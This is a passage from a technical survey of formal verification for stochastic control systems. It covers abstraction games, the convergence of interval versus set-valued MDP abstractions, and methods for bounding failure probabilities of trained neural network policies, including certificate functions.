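The program uses the results of such operations to build a game between the controller and an opponent. In each cell, the controller picks a range of inputs that can lead to the same cells. For example, from $[0,2]$, the inputs from 0.1 to 1 can lead to either of the two cells but never outside. The opponent then picks the exact position in the cell and the exact input in the range, which determines the cells that the system may enter next. The game moves to one of these cells at random, each with equal probability,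 since the true probabilities don't affect whether the controller wins with probability 1.

The program solves this game twice. In the adversarial version, the opponent tries to make the controller fail. If the controller still wins with probability 1, every state in the cell is satisfying. In the cooperative version, the opponent helps the controller. If the controller still cannot win with probability 1, every state in the cell is non-satisfying. All other cells are undecided. The cell $[0,2]$ is undecided at first because an adversarial opponent can keep the system in the cell by picking position 0 and input 0.1 at every step, while a cooperative opponent can pick a position near 2.

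The method labels a state non-satisfying even if the best controller succeeds from it with probability 0.999. It gives the same label to states from which success is impossible.

The game must include the chance moves. Suppose each attempt reaches the goal with probability one half and otherwise leaves the system where it was. An opponent that also controlled the noise could make every attempt fail, although this has probability 0 in the real system. Svoreňová and colleagues point out that a game without chance could therefore wrongly label some states non-satisfying.

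### Splitting the undecided cells

To enlarge the satisfying set, the program separates the states from which some input is certain to lead to a satisfying cell. In the example, these are the positions from 1.1 to 2. The program must also divide the inputs, because it works with ranges of inputs and only the input 1 works at position 1.1. If one range is from 0.55 to 1, every input in it leads from $[1.55,2]$ to the goal, so the next game labels $[1.55,2]$ satisfying. It also labels $[1.1,1.55]$ satisfying, because the same inputs lead from there to at least 1.55. A second round can decide the remaining positions in the same way.

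To enlarge the non-satisfying set, the program finds and splits off states from which every input could lead into a non-satisfying cell.

The labels are correct after every round. From each satisfying state, the program can also produce a controller that succeeds with probability 1. Later rounds can only add to the two decided sets, so a user who stops early keeps everything found so far. If no undecided cells remain, the program has found the exact set of satisfying states.

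Refinement may leave some cells undecided forever. Svoreňová and colleagues give an example in which a state moves in a square of side 3 and the goal is the unit square in the middle. Inputs can move the state by up to 1.5 in each direction, and noise can move it by up to 0.5. From each state, only the input aimed exactly at the goal's centre is certain to reach the goal in one step. This input is different for each state, so they conclude that no finite partition can solve the problem.

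This argument works if the state must be in the goal after one step, but the example only requires the state to get there eventually, and nine cells are enough for that. From each unit square, the controller can move the whole square onto the goal by adding −1, 0 or 1 in each direction. The noise then carries the state at most 0.5 beyond the goal, so it stays inside the large square. If the noise is uniform, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/4, and the controller can keep trying.

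### The double-integrator test

The paper's case study is a double integrator, a body whose acceleration the controller sets. Its position lies between −5 and 5 and its velocity between −3 and 3, with noise of up to 0.1 in each. The controller has to bring both into the range from −1 to 1.

| Round | States in the game | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial partition | 13 | 27 | 3 seconds |
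| First refinement | 85 | 712 | 7 minutes |
| Second refinement | 131 | 1,262 | 19 minutes |
| Third refinement | 250 | 2,724 | 56 minutes |

A simpler algorithm, which applies the polytope operations directly to the system, found the exact set of satisfying states in less than two seconds. But it only handles reachability and doesn't produce a controller. The game method finds this set and produces a controller for any GR(1) formula, but the time to build the game can grow exponentially with the number of cells. Svoreňová and colleagues conclude that their design would be too slow for more complex tasks such as repeated surveillance.

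### Nonlinear systems and long-run averages

*Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to nonlinear systems and to every ω-regular requirement, meaning every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. The method uses a grid and computes two sets of next cells for each cell and input. The larger set contains every cell the system might enter, and the smaller contains only those it enters with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ from every point of the current cell. The opponent must include the whole smaller set among the possible next cells and may add one cell from the larger set.

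The fixed $\varepsilon$ matters because a continuous system can pass through infinitely many different states, with a smaller chance of success each time. If the probability of leaving a cell is 1/4 at the first step, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the probability of never leaving is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)=\frac12.$$

The system has a positive chance of leaving at every step, but half of all runs stay forever.

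Majumdar and colleagues also use the yes-or-no answer to compute a lower bound on the probability of success. They first find a set $W$ of states from which a controller succeeds with probability 1, then compute the probability of reaching $W$. On a finite MDP, the best controller's probability of success equals the highest probability of reaching the set of all such states, but on a continuous system it can be higher. That set can even be empty when some controller succeeds with positive probability, and the lower bound then stays at 0 however small the cells become.

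On benchmarks from earlier work, their tool was up to about 150 times faster and used up to about 150 times less memory than a tool based on interval MDPs. Part of the difference may come from the programming languages, since their tool is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Hahn and colleagues study hybrid systems that jump between modes, such as heating and cooling, and in which the environment also makes choices. In their example, a faulty thermostat occasionally checks itself and detects the fault with probability 0.7 at each check, while the environment decides, within given limits, how fast the temperature falls. The more precise of their two games therefore has three players: the controller, the environment and a player that picks the concrete state. This game gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a mode, and splitting a cell never loosens them. But Hahn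 and colleagues cannot guarantee that refinement ends, because verification is undecidable even for much simpler hybrid systems without probabilities.

Hahn and colleagues also bound long-run averages, such as power consumption per hour or the share of time the thermostat spends checking itself. Two extra variables record the time and the reward since the last jump between modes. For an upper bound, the game combines the highest reward in a cell with the shortest time. If a cell covers checks that have lasted between 0.3 and 0.9 time units, the game counts 0.9 units of checking but only 0.3 units of elapsed time, so the bound is loose until the cells are small. They knew of no algorithm that solves two-player games of this kind when steps take different amounts of time, but expected existing methods could be extended.

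### When smaller cells give worse bounds

In interval models, a finer partition can lower the guaranteed probability for some states, as Dutreix, Huh and Coogan (2020) warn in *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives*. They prevent part of this loss by saving sets of states identified in the coarser model before each split.

*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with two random timers. The first runs for a time drawn uniformly from 3 to 4, and the second for a time drawn uniformly from 0 to 4. The first timer runs out before the second with probability 1/8. The abstraction records only which interval each time falls in, and if the two intervals overlap or touch, either timer may run out first. With the intervals $[0,2]$ and $[2,4]$ for the second timer, the upper bound on this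 probability is 1/2. With $[0,1]$, $[1,3]$ and $[3,4]$, it rises to 3/4, because $[1,3]$ touches the first timer's interval, $[3,4]$.

The second division has more intervals, but it drops the old boundary at 2. The paper suggests that keeping all old boundaries might prevent such losses in its setting and make it possible to prove convergence. For interval MDPs, keeping them is not enough, as an example below shows.

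### A condition for convergence

In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian give a condition under which the lower and upper bounds do meet in the limit. It applies to any model with an ambiguity set for each cell and action, and to tasks in linear temporal logic over finite traces with a time limit of $T$ steps. They assume that:

- the engineer knows the equation $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,w_t)$ and the distribution of the noise, the noise is bounded, and there are finitely many actions;
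- the safe region is closed and bounded, and the borders of the goal and other regions have zero volume;
- the next state has a probability density with a finite upper limit;
- $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L_f$, so that moving the state and the noise by a total distance $d$ moves the next state by at most $L_f d$.

The condition concerns how different the distributions in one ambiguity set can be. Gracia and Lahijanian measure this with the Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W$, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If two distributions differ only in that 0.4 of the probability sits half a metre further to the right, their distance is 0.2 metres. Each cell has a representative point, so distributions over cells are also distributions over points in space. The ambiguity diameter is the largest distance within any ambiguity set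 of a safe cell:

$$\phi=\max_{s,a}\ \max_{\gamma,\gamma'\in\Gamma_{s,a}}\mathcal W(\gamma,\gamma').$$

Let $\eta$ be half the diameter of the largest cell. By the theorem, if $\phi$ goes to 0 as $\eta$ does, then the lower bound, the upper bound and the controller's actual probability of success all converge to the highest achievable probability. This convergence holds for every formula and time limit, and it is uniform over the starting states.

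The proof first bounds the error of one step. If $\phi$ is small, the adversary can move probability only a short distance on average, which barely changes the expected value where the value varies gradually. The value can jump at the border of a region, for example from 0.6 just outside the goal to 1 inside it. But the density is bounded and the borders have no volume, so the next state is unlikely to fall very close to a border. The total error over $T$ steps is at most the sum of the one-step errors, and this sum goes to 0 because $T$ is fixed. The theorem therefore does not cover tasks without a time limit.

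The resulting algorithm chooses a sequence of cell sizes that shrinks to 0. For each size, it builds the model and computes the two bounds and a controller. It stops when the largest gap between the bounds is at most $\varepsilon$, and the controller is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one. If the condition holds, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds for any $\varepsilon>0$.

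The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds or cells needed. The program may use earlier results to choose which cells to split first, but every cell has to shrink in the limit.

### Why set-valued models converge

A set-valued model built from reachable sets satisfies the condition. The program divides both the states and the noise into pieces of diameter at most $2\eta$. The states that the system can enter from one cell with noise from one slice then lie at most $L_f(2\eta+2\eta)=4L_f\eta$ apart. If the centre of each cell represents it, the centres of the cells touched by this reachable set lie at most $\eta$ outside it. The adversary can therefore move the probability of that slice by at most $(4L_f+2)\eta$. The same limit applies to every slice, so

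$$\phi\le(4L_f+2)\,\eta,$$

which goes to 0 with $\eta$. For $L_f=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the diameter is at most 0.06.

### Why interval models can get stuck

An interval model built from the same reachable sets does not record which slice the probability came from. Suppose a robot's next heading is equally likely to be any direction, and we divide the circle of headings into $n$ equal cells and the noise into $n$ equally likely slices. Each slice's reachable set touches three neighbouring cells. The true probability of each cell is $1/n$, but the model's lower limit is 0 because no reachable set fits inside one cell, and its upper limit is $3/n$ because three slices can reach each cell.

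The goal is one third of the circle, and the true probability of pointing into it after one step is 1/3. The interval adversary can put all the probability in the goal by giving each of the $n/3$ goal cells a probability of $3/n$. It can also put all the probability outside the goal. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1 for every $n$.

The set-valued adversary has to keep each slice's probability within its own three cells. It has no choice for the $n/3-2$ slices whose cells all lie in the goal, and only $n/3+2$ slices can reach the goal at all:

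| Cells | Interval bounds | Set-valued bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | [0, 1] | [0.267, 0.400] |
| 300 | [0, 1] | [0.327, 0.340] |
| 3,000 | [0, 1] | [0.3327, 0.3340] |

The interval for each cell narrows as $n$ grows, but the number of cells grows at the same rate, so the total width of the intervals stays at 3. The adversary can still concentrate the probability in one third of the circle or in the opposite third. Moving the probability from one third to the other takes all of it at least a sixth of the way round the circle, so the ambiguity diameter does not go to 0.

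The same example shows how splitting a cell can make bounds worse. If the whole goal is a single cell, $n/3-2$ reachable sets fit inside it, and the interval model gives the same bounds as the set-valued one. Cutting this cell into $n/3$ smaller ones keeps every old boundary but changes the interval model's bounds to 0 and 1.

Dividing the noise more finely wouldn't help much. Even a single noise value shifts a cell of headings to a range of the same width, which usually overlaps two cells. Gracia and Lahijanian's *Beyond Interval MDPs* adds intervals on groups of cells, but this helps only partly. On the circle, each group of three neighbouring cells would get the interval $[1/n,5/n]$. If $n$ is a multiple of 9, this improves the bounds for the goal to $[1/9,5/9]$, but again they stay the same as $n$ grows.

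The proof in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* relies on the same effect. Its example has one action, a uniform grid and a one-step task in which half the noise leads to the goal. The dynamics stretch cells, so every reachable set overlaps at least two cells and every lower limit is 0. Adding the upper limits of the goal cells counts this half of the noise at least twice, so the sum is at least 1. The adversary can therefore again put all or none of the probability in the goal, which makes the bounds 0 and 1 at every resolution, while the true probability is 0.5.

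Gracia and Lahijanian state the result for systems that stretch some region in one step. Their proof constructs a particular system, so it rules out a general guarantee but does not show that intervals fail on every system of this kind. They argue that the problem persists even if the goal is a single cell, because over several steps the same thing can happen to the set of states from which the goal can be reached. For grids with cells of different sizes, they offer evidence but no proof.

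The result also doesn't apply to all interval MDPs. On the circle, the exact interval for each cell is $[1/n,1/n]$, which leaves the adversary no choice. More generally, suppose the next state lies on a line of length 1 and its density changes with the current state at a rate of at most $h$. The exact probability of entering one of $n$ equal cells then varies by at most $h/n^2$ within a starting cell, so the total width of the $n$ intervals is at most $h/n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. Gracia and Lahijanian say that earlier interval methods with the tightest possible bounds, for example for linear systems with Gaussian noise, also converge. But such bounds are hard to compute for general nonlinear systems.

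A vanishing ambiguity diameter is sufficient for convergence, but Gracia and Lahijanian leave open whether it is necessary. Their definition of convergence covers every formula and every time limit. For a single task, the bounds can meet even if the diameter does not vanish, for example when the task succeeds wherever the system goes next.

### Two experiments

Gracia and Lahijanian compared the two models on a heating problem with one variable. The controller had to bring the temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps while keeping it between 19 and 22. With the set-valued model, the gap between the bounds fell below 0.02 in eight rounds of refinement, and the last round used 1,280 cells and 256 slices of noise. Refining the interval model brought no improvement.

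The second experiment was a cart that has to reach a charging station within 60 steps. It must avoid obstacles, and if it drives through water, it has to dry off on a carpet before charging. Refinement tightened the set-valued bounds but did not seem to help the interval bounds, which were close to 0 and 1 in much of the space. (The paper describes the noise in this experiment as Gaussian, which is unbounded, so the theorem's assumptions do not strictly cover it.)

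## How is a neural network policy checked after training?

In most of the methods described so far, the program that builds the finite model also chooses the controller's actions. After deep reinforcement learning, a trained network determines the actions, so the verifier does not have to choose them. But to find where the system can go from a block, the verifier must account for the network's output at every point in that block, which is difficult because the network is a function with thousands of weights.

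### Why single decisions are not enough

Marzari and colleagues separate step-wise checks, which examine one decision, from multi-step checks, which examine whole runs. A step-wise check searches a given set of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The inputs are the sensor readings for that situation, with some allowance for noise, and the forbidden output is the action "forward". General-purpose neural network verifiers, the most mature tools in the field, can run such checks without a model of the environment. Some map whole regions of bad inputs. On one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input that leads to a forbidden action, and an approximate method covered 91% of that region in 13 seconds.

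A policy can pass a step-wise check and still fail. In one of Bacci and Parker's benchmarks, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy can only speed up or slow down the following car by 1 metre per second each second. If the following car starts 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second, it hits the car in front even if it brakes the whole way, because it needs a gap of at least 8 metres to slow to 28 metres per second in time. A policy that brakes the whole way would still pass a check that it always brakes when the car is close and fast.

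Small risks at each step also add up. If a randomised policy picks a fatal action with probability at most 0.01 in every state, its probability of failing within 100 steps can be as high as $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 0.63.

A multi-step check treats the network and its environment as one system and bounds the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state. It takes much more computation than a single-step check and needs a model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so results from different papers are seldom comparable.

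### Exact answers when the states are discrete

If the system has a manageable number of discrete states, no abstraction is necessary. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state, query the network in every state they reach, and follow each action to which the network gives a positive probability. Averaging over the actions turns the MDP into a Markov chain:

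$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

If the network picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving there. The model checker Storm then solves the resulting Markov chain. Since the program only queries the network, the number of layers and neurons doesn't matter, but the policy must choose actions based only on the current state.

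Gross and Spieker tested policies for three simple games. For comparison, they analysed a policy that always takes the network's most likely action, and computed the maximum over all policies.

| Game and event | States reached | Trained policy | Most likely action only | Maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever colliding | 40,960 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
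| Avoidance: colliding in under 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but the policy as trained, which samples its actions, is certain to collide eventually. Removing the randomness to make a policy easier to analyse can therefore reverse the result.

Checking took about 22 minutes for each of the two larger games, almost all of it spent building the chain. Storm built and solved the complete MDPs in at most two seconds, so most of the 22 minutes was presumably spent querying the network state by state.

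### A fixed policy with faulty actions

With real-valued states, the program can't query the network in every state. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, deals with this for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The physics is deterministic too, so the only randomness comes from faults in carrying out the actions. In their tests, actions are "sticky", meaning that the system has a 0.2 probability of executing each one twice.

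The program starts from boxes of initial states and does the following for each box:

1. It divides the box into pieces on which the network always picks the same action.
2. For each piece, it computes one box that encloses every state the system can enter if the action runs once, and another for the case where it runs twice.
3. It adds these two boxes to the model as successors, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

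It repeats this for $k$ steps. Any box that touches the failure set counts as failed. Unlike a grid, the model contains only boxes that the policy may reach.

The first step uses branch and bound to find where the network picks action $a$. The program adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks $a$ and positive where it doesn't. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on that output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks $a$ everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, the network never picks $a$ there. Otherwise the program cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half, until every piece is decided or smaller than a set size.

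In the games of Kwiatkowska and colleagues, player 1 chooses the concrete state and player 2 chooses the action. When checking a trained network, the network determines the action, so only player 1's choice remains and the model is an ordinary MDP. Each choice in this MDP stands for a piece of the box in which the real state may lie. The maximum probability of failure over these choices is an upper bound on the real probability. If the bound for an initial box is too high, the program splits that box and recomputes its part of the model.

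Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, and a cart-pole, whose state is four. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. In both cases the program could analyse seven steps ahead. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states and took roughly 50 minutes, and the cart-pole model had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. After 50 refinement steps, the pendulum model had grown to 225,000 states, and the region with a failure bound of exactly zero had also grown. For the cart-pole, the bounds were close to zero over large parts of the initial region, but not everywhere.

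### A policy that chooses at random

Many training methods produce a policy that picks each action with some probability. Within one block, the network may push left with probability 0.9 at one point and 0.4 at another, so no single distribution describes the whole block. Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore build an interval MDP. They again assume that the physics is deterministic and known, so the intervals come from the network's varying action probabilities, not from noise in the physics.

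The model combines two abstractions. The environment abstraction $\hat E$ maps a block $\hat s$ and an action $a$ to a block that contains $E(s,a)$, the true next state, for every $s$ in $\hat s$. The policy abstraction gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action throughout the block:

$$\hat\pi_L(\hat s,a)\le\pi(s)(a)\le\hat\pi_U(\hat s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s\in\hat s.$$

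The program divides each block into pieces $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_m$ so that these bounds are fairly close together on each piece. As in the 2020 method, each piece is one choice in the model. The upper limit on the probability of moving from piece $\hat s_j$ to a successor $\hat s'$ is the sum of $\hat\pi_U(\hat s_j,a)$ over all actions $a$ that lead there, and the lower limit is the same sum with $\hat\pi_L$.

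Robust value iteration then maximises over both the pieces and the probabilities within the intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that for every concrete state $s$ in a block $\hat s$,

$$\Pr_s(\text{failure within }k\text{ steps})\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_{\hat s}^{\max\max}(\text{failure within }k\text{ steps}).$$

At each step, the real state lies in one of the pieces, the real action probabilities lie within the intervals, and the real next state lies in the successor block. The maximum is therefore at least the value of the real run.

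They also compute a max-min value, which maximises over the pieces and minimises over the probabilities. This value is not a lower bound on the probability of failure, for two reasons. First, it uses the most dangerous piece, while a lower bound would have to use the safest. Second, a block counts as failed if any of its states is a failure state, so when a successor block overlaps the failure set even slightly, every value in the model can be 1 even though no real run ever fails. The max-min value can still help decide which blocks to split.

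### Bounding the network's probabilities

The networks in these tests use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum $y$ of their inputs and output $z=\max(y,0)$. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent such a neuron exactly. It uses a variable $d$ that is either 0 or 1 and a constant $M$ larger than any value that can occur:

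$$0\le z-y\le Md,\qquad 0\le z\le M(1-d).$$

The constraints force $z=y$ if $d=0$ and $z=0$ if $d=1$. With one such pair for every neuron and linear inequalities for the block, a solver can find the highest and lowest scores that the last layer gives each action. The pendulum has three actions, so this takes six optimisation problems per piece.

The network turns these scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j=e^{x_j}/\sum_i e^{x_i}$. Softmax is not linear, so the solver can't maximise $p_j$ directly. But $p_j$ rises with the action's own score and falls as the other scores rise. If every score $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the highest possible probability therefore combines the action's own score at its maximum with all the others at their minimum, and the lowest does the reverse:

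$$\hat\pi_U(a_j)=\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\neq j}e^{l_i}},\qquad \hat\pi_L(a_j)=\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j}+\sum_{i\neq j}e^{u_i}}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has $1-l_i$ in place of $l_i$, apparently a misprint, since it could give an upper bound that is too low.)

Suppose two actions have scores in $[1,2]$ and $[0,1]$. The probability of the first action is then between 0.5 and 0.881. These bounds can be loose because the extreme scores need not occur at the same point. If the first score is always exactly 1 higher than the second, the true probability is 0.731 everywhere in the piece.

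### Choosing where to split

The program splits a piece if the gap between the probability bounds is larger than a threshold $\varphi$ for at least one action. In the example the gap is 0.381, so a threshold of 0.33 would cause a split and a threshold of 0.5 would not.

To avoid solving optimisation problems for pieces that obviously need splitting, the program first queries the network at 1,000 random points in the piece. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than $\varphi$, it splits at once. It chooses the cut by treating the points on one side as "takes the action" and those on the other as "doesn't take it", and then measuring how well this fits the sampled probabilities $p_i$. The measure is the cross-entropy

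$$H=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(Y_i\log p_i+(1-Y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big),$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 on the first side and 0 on the second. For four points in a row with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, cutting in the middle gives 0.16 and cutting after the first point gives 0.51, so the program cuts in the middle. It tries every direction that the shape of the blocks allows and takes the cut with the lowest value. A minimum width prevents it from slicing off very thin pieces.

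Random sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because it only influences where the cuts go. Before the program accepts a piece, it computes the bounds by optimising over all points in that piece.

### What the 2022 method could prove

Bacci and Parker ran tests on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons each. Besides the car, the tasks were keeping a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle and keeping a pendulum upright. The blocks were rectangles, octagons or more general polygons. The program could optionally merge a new block into an earlier one that contained it, which saves time but can loosen the bound. The table shows some of the results.

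| Task | Steps | Blocks | Threshold $\varphi$ | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| | | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| | | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| | | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
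| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

With octagons, the method proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from rectangles is entirely due to the abstraction's imprecision. Some rectangles grew so large that they contained most of the states the policy visits and overlapped with the failure set. For cruise control and the pendulum, nobody can tell how much of the upper bound is real risk, because the method gives no lower bound. More general polygons did not help with cruise control, where they gave a bound of 0.47 with merging and $\varphi=0.33$, compared with 0.078 for octagons.

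The horizons are short, and most are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. In cruise control, the starting states include a car that is 3 metres behind the lead car and travelling 4 metres per second faster. That car collides within about 0.84 seconds whatever the policy does. Since the bound of 0.031 covers every starting state, the seven steps must end before that collision. The result is correct, but it gives little information about a drive that lasts minutes.

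Checking a longer horizon takes more computation because each step adds new blocks, many of which need splitting, and because each enclosing block is a little larger than the set of states it contains. This excess carries over into the next step.

### Certificate functions

A certificate function $B$ bounds the probability of failure without following the system step by step. It assigns every state a nonnegative number, which is at least 1 on every unsafe state. From every safe state, the expected value of $B$ after one step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a state $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$.

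To see why, freeze each run at the moment it first enters an unsafe state, and let $x_k$ be the state after $k$ steps. The expected value of $B$ never rises, so it is still at most $B(x_0)$ after $k$ steps. Runs that have failed contribute at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{failure within }k\text{ steps})\ \le\ \mathbb E[B(x_k)]\ \le\ B(x_0).$$

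The right-hand side does not depend on $k$, so the bound also holds without a time limit.

For example, suppose the machine always makes careful attempts, and let $B$ be 1 for *failed*, 0 for *done* and 0.25 for *working*. From *working*, the expected value of $B$ after one attempt is $0.6\times0.25+0.1\times1+0.3\times0=0.25$, so it doesn't rise. The true probability of failure from *working* is also 0.25. In general, the failure probability is the smallest certificate, but it is usually too complicated to compute, so the aim is to find a simpler function that is only slightly above it.

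Some systems have no useful certificate of this kind. For example, if Gaussian noise makes eventual failure certain, $B$ must be at least 1 everywhere. A weaker certificate covers only the first $H$ steps and lets the expected value of $B$ rise by at most $\beta$ per step. If $B$ is at most $\eta$ on the initial states, the probability of failure within those $H$ steps is at most $\eta+\beta H$.

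*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares such certificates with finite models on the same task. A number starts between −0.25 and 0.25, changes at each step by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The paper reports the probability of staying safe, which the table converts into the probability of failure.

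| Method | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| Certificate, polynomial of degree 4 | 0.173 |
| Certificate, polynomial of degree 16 | 0.161 |
| Certificate, neural network | 0.198 |
| Finite model with intervals, 20 cells | 0.249 |
| Finite model with intervals, 100 cells | 0.025 |
| True value | 0.012 |

The certificates give better bounds than the coarse finite model, but the finer finite model gives a far better bound than any of them. A more complex polynomial hardly helps, because the constant $\beta$ has to cover the largest rise anywhere in the safe region, and the bound adds $\beta$ at every step. The problem is clearest with the simplest certificate, which is 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. Near the edge of the range, the probability of leaving in one step is about 0.5, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the bound after ten steps is 5, which is useless because a probability is at most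 1. A finite model computes a separate worst case for each cell and number of remaining steps.

Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bounds of an interval model with exact limits converge to the best achievable probability of staying safe as a uniform grid becomes finer. Certificates of this kind have no such convergence guarantee, but they require solving only one optimisation problem. That problem may be hard, though for linear or polynomial systems it often needs no grid.

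### Why a neural certificate often needs a grid

The convenient cases usually don't apply when the policy is a neural network, so researchers often make the certificate a neural network too. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, by Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), does this for reach-avoid tasks without a time limit. Their certificate $V$ is at most 1 on the initial states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ on the unsafe ones, where $\rho$ is the required probability of success. Dividing $V$ by $1/(1-\rho)$ gives the conditions above, with an initial value of at most $1-\rho$. The expected value of $V$ must also fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the goal, which ensures that the system doesn't stay safe forever without reaching the goal.

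Even if a trained network appears to meet these conditions, they must be proved at every point of a continuous space. Badings and colleagues evaluate the expected next value of the certificate $V$ on a grid of points and require a margin at each one. If the dynamics, the policy and the certificate have Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_V$, moving the state by a distance $\tau$ changes the expected next value by at most $\tau K$, where $K=L_VL_f(L_\pi+1)$. The condition therefore holds throughout a grid cell if the expected next value at its grid point is more than $\tau K$ below the lowest value of $V$ in the cell. They also divide the noise into cells to bound the expected value.

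The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a finite model. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that the work of proving a neural certificate valid generally grows this way. But the grid is only used to check what happens in one step. Errors do not build up from step to step, so a long horizon does not make the check harder.

High guarantees cause a separate problem, because they require an extremely fine grid. For $\rho=0.999999$, the certificate must rise from 1 on the initial states to a million on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In an example with $\rho=0.9999$, this allows grid points more than 60 times as far apart in each dimension, so a two-dimensional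 grid needs at least 3,600 times fewer points. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

The researchers compared their method with their own implementation of the earlier approach, using networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On a pendulum, the earlier approach proved a success probability of 0.8 in about 12 minutes on average, but it could not reliably prove 0.9 within half an hour. The new method proved 0.999999 in just over two minutes. The table gives the highest probability the new method proved on each group of tasks.

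| Tasks | State variables | Proven probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, including the pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 seconds |
| One preliminary test | 4 | 0.9999 | Up to 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

These guarantees are far stronger than Bacci and Parker's failure bound of 0.057 over six steps, but their pendulum was a different problem. Their policy chose at random whether to push left, push right or do nothing, whereas Badings and colleagues use a policy whose output varies gradually with the state, and add bounded noise to the physics. This grid check does not cover a deterministic policy that switches abruptly from a left push to a right push, because such a policy has no Lipschitz constant.

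The two methods also differ in which policy they verify. When the check of Badings and colleagues finds a point that clearly breaks a condition, their program retrains the policy along with the certificate, so the final guarantee holds for the adjusted policy, not the one that reinforcement learning originally produced. Bacci and Parker leave the policy unchanged.

*VeRecycle*, a 2025 paper on reusing certificates after a system changes, describes this loop of training and checking as the state of the art for nonlinear systems and neural policies.

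### Certificates from the policy's own training

Reinforcement learning often computes a value function $V^\pi$, which estimates the total future reward from each state and counts later rewards less. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, this function already contains a certificate. If the policy receives a reward of 1 for every step in the goal and each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma<1$, the certificate is

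$$W(s)=\frac1{1-\gamma}-V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing, the goal is final, and $\gamma=0.9$. The value is 10 in the goal and about 8.18 before it, so $W$ is 0 in the goal and about 1.82 before it. After one attempt, the expected value of $W$ drops to about 0.91.

The theorem covers continuous states and a large class of requirements on infinite runs, but it assumes that the policy meets the requirement with probability 1 and that the expected waiting time has an upper limit. It doesn't give a bound for a policy that fails one time in a thousand. Abate and colleagues tested the theorem on a small grid world where they could compute the value function exactly. In a continuous system, a trained network only approximates the value function, so someone would still have to check the result at every point, which raises the difficulties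 described above.

### Larger networks and policies with memory

*BernBRS* (2026) analyses a trained controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The controller has 17 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 6 outputs, compared with two to four inputs in Bacci and Parker's tests. The paper uses backward reachability, which looks for the set of states from which a system can enter a given set, whereas the methods above bound a probability. The controller's neurons compute polynomials instead of the usual functions, and its training accounts for how much each output can vary over a small box of inputs.

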